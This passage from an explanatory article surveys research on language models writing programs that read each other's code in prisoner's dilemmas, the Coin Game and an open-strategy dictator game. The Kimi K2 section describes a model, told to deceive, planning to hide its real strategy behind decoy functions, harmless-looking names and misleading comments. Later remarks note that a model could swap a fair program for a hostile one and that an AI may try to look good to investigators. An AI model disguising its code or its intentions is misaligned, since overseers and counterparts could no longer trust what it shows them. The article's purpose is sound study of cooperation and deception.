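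To check whether models relied on names such as "Tit for Tat", the researchers made two more versions of the code. In the first, they deleted the comments and gave the strategies meaningless names. In the second, they also replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

| Model | Original code | Strategy names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
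|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models rarely needed the names, but they did worse on programs that make random choices. All twelve models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

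The question in SPARC is narrower than the one a player has to answer. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both count as cooperative, although a player could exploit only the second. To tell them apart, a model would also have to predict how each program responds to defection.

### Ten matches and ten programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten matches, and each copy wrote a new program for every match. It first received the opponent's program from the previous match and the history of play, then described its strategy in English and turned the description into Python. During the match, each program received the opponent's current code as text and could analyse it before every move.

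One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The other game was the Coin Game, which Foerster and colleagues had used to test LOLA. The researchers gave the models three goals. Self-interested models had to maximise their score. Cooperative models had to do so without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive models could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code.

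Models with any of the three goals generally scored best against a cooperative opponent. The self-interested and deceptive models exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive models did not score much more than their opponents. In simulated populations where goals that scored higher became more common, self-interested models took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive models were both stable.

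GPT-4o classified how each program related to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative models mostly wrote defences, and they were the main group to copy parts of the opponent's program. Deceptive models tried hardest to exploit weaknesses, and only they used feints with any frequency. From the second match on, 9.9% of the classifications were for programs with no clear link to the opponent's previous one.

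### A disguised program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive model's plan and program from the ninth match of a Coin Game run. The model had detected that its opponent always chose coins by a simple rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and to hide this with a decoy function named "naive_greedy_move", harmless-looking names for the functions that carried out the real strategy, and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved greedy rule.

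In simplified form, the finished program is:

```
for each move I could make:
    predict the opponent's next step
    score = value of any coin I would reach
            - value of any coin the opponent would reach
play the move with the highest score
```

The board is a grid of three by three squares whose edges wrap around. Suppose the program plays blue and stands in the centre, with the blue coin on its left and the red coin on its right. The red player stands in the top left corner, directly above the blue coin. The program values its own coin at 1 and the other player's coin at 2, so it calculates:

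| Move | Coin the program reaches | Coin it expects the opponent to reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Red, worth 2 | Blue, worth 2 | 0 |
| Left | Blue, worth 1 | Blue, worth 2 | −1 |
| Up or down | None | Blue, worth 2 | −2 |

The program moves right and takes the red coin, so it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. But it wrongly predicts that the red player will go for the blue coin, because it mixes up the two coins when it applies the opponent's rule. According to the model's own analysis, the red player would head for the red coin here.

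The mistake has no effect, because the program predicts the same step whichever move it considers, so the prediction lowers every score by the same amount. Without the prediction, the scores would be 2, 1 and 0, and the program would still move right. In practice, it takes the opponent's coin if that coin is next to it, otherwise its own coin if that is next to it, and otherwise makes the first move on its list. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the program as a one-step minimax search, which was the model's plan, but the code does not carry it out.

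Most of the disguise is also missing from the finished program, which has no decoy function or misleading comment and simulates the opponent in a plainly visible loop. One likely reason is that the researchers' coding instructions were to write only the function, without comments or explanations. GPT-4o saw the private plans as well as the code when it classified the programs, whereas the opponents saw only the code. GPT-4o's count of feints may therefore include some that appeared only in the plans.

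The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well disguises work. SPARC suggests that scrambling names would not fool a good model for long. But SPARC did not test false names or comments, which give the reader a reason to believe something untrue instead of just withholding a clue. The models were also told to deceive, so their feints don't show how often a model would choose deception on its own.

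### When the model can rewrite the program

The disguised program never uses the opponent's current code. It relies on the rule the model found in the previous match, so it would still predict the old behaviour if the opponent had changed its program. This was part of a wider trend that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found by tracing how far the opponent's code influenced each program's calculations. The influence peaked in the first match and then fell sharply. In the first match the model has no earlier program to study, so any analysis of the opponent has to happen while the program runs. After that, the model can read the opponent's earlier code itself between matches.

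In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat, which the researchers call nearly optimal. Two tit-for-tat programs get 30 points each over ten rounds. But a program that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat programs are not a program equilibrium. A program that reads its opponent's code can protect itself by checking whether the opponent will defect in the last round and defecting first. Some entrants in the 2014 tournament did this by simulation. The models' programs lost this protection when they stopped reading code.

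A model may avoid writing a program that defects in the tenth round because the other model can respond with a harsher program in the next match, as in ordinary repeated games. Each program is an action that the other model reacts to afterwards, so the actions-only assumption holds between matches. It fails only when a program responds to the opponent's current code.

A published program binds its author only while it runs. A model could write a fair program for one match, let the opponent study it, and submit a hostile one for the next. An opponent that had studied only the old program would be unprepared, but a program that reads the current code could still defend itself. In Duclaux and colleagues' theory, the program can include the model's weights. If those weights are fixed and readable, they also determine how the model will rewrite its code. In the Kimi experiment, however, the opponent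 could read only the Python, not the model that wrote it.

### Matching, simulating, proving or searching for words

In theory, programs can sustain cooperation by comparing code, running the opponent or searching for a proof. The Kimi models mostly read the opponent's last program instead, found its weaknesses or strengths, and wrote a reply designed for that opponent. The disguised program contains a kind of simulation, but it runs a copied rule rather than the opponent's actual code. The researchers describe no program that searched for proofs, and they leave open whether programs written by models could meet machine-checked safety standards.

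In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested ways to judge similarity, such as comparing how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the code, or trusting very short programs. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Across ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

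Unlike two CliqueBots, these programs could cooperate even though their texts differed. But the instructions recommended starting with cooperation and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the analysis was unclear. Two programs with that fallback would cooperate even if they learned nothing useful from each other's code, and the experiment had no comparison group that did not read code. The programs also played only against others written for the same purpose. A hostile author could write a program that is full of the word "COOPERATE" but defects. The search for "quine" exposed the same weakness in 2013.

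### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that the code is becoming unnecessary. A sensible entrant today would submit a program that sends the opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary, so players might as well publish the summaries instead. Cooper and colleagues had also suggested that a prompt can serve as a program if a language model interprets it.

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player publishes a short strategy in English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. A language model reads both strategies and works out what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays dictator to every strategy, including itself. A player who receives v units gets ln(1 + v) points, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

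When two players have each been dictator once, their payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much. With the payoffs used in the rest of this discussion, the benefit of cooperating is only twice the cost.

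| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who refuse to share with selfish players | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with a player that always shares | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Other conditional cooperators | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone whose strategy seems kind or cooperative | 55.62 |
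| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose decision depends on the recipient in a complex way | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous did poorly because Selfish and three of the conditional strategies took from it. Only the top three strategies are undominated, meaning that no other strategy or mixture does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

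Two Mirrors face the same circularity as two programs that simulate each other. Each should share if the other would, so sharing and taking are both consistent. The grounded FairBot avoids this problem by having a small chance of cooperating outright, and the proof-based FairBot avoids it by using Löb's theorem. Here the language model simply chose sharing. In the reasoning that Glass prints, Mirror plays Universalizability, which checks whether copies of Mirror would share with each other. The model compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and concluded that they would. Logic alone doesn't require that answer, so the cooperation depends partly on how the judge interprets the author's intentions.

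The choice of judge made little difference in this tournament. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of them. The disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous to selfish players. Players have a reason to state their strategies clearly, because a player who loses a share through unclear wording loses about five times what a dictator saves by taking.

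Two strategies that both reward cooperation can punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because unconditional sharing helps selfish players survive. Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous, so it and the coalition take from each other. Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies became more common. In about 80% of runs from random starting mixtures, Generous almost disappeared, and Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator each ended up with a third of the population. In the rest, Chivalry survived and protected Generous. This second outcome is stable only if the benefit of sharing is more than four times its cost, so it would not be stable with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

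The ranking depends on which nine strategies took part. If everyone else is Selfish, no other strategy earns more than Selfish does, so everyone taking is still a Nash equilibrium. The rules also prevented players from rewriting their strategies after others had read them, because the judge applied the same text that the other players read. Glass acknowledges that, outside the game, an AI system may be trying to look good to whoever investigates it.

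### Commitments that a third party enforces

Players can also make their promises binding without showing each other any code. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. In one arrangement, a player can let a mediator choose its move, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Against a player who delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against a player who doesn't, delegating and defecting earn the same. The mediator works much like a shared CliqueBot, except that an added comment or space can't break the agreement.

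Another arrangement is a contract that transfers points between players. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Six language models proposed mediators and contracts, voted on them, and played under the winning proposal. The researchers compared this with repeated play and with reputation systems that show a player's past behaviour towards others. A score of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating. In the last column, models that earned more had become more common:

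| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these arrangements except the simpler reputation system can sustain full cooperation in the strongest sense the researchers consider. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models' results may differ because of how easily a model can see what an arrangement changes. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas a reputation system requires the model to interpret a history, and the models did worse when that history was more detailed.

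The benchmark doesn't include readable programs, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work. Glass proposes adding published strategies to the benchmark, and suggests that models defect in single games as much because they can't read each other's strategies as because of how they reason. The dictator tournament doesn't test this, because its models applied strategies rather than choosing them. To test it directly, researchers could let the models that defect in a single game publish a binding strategy before playing, and check whether they write Mirror or Selfish.
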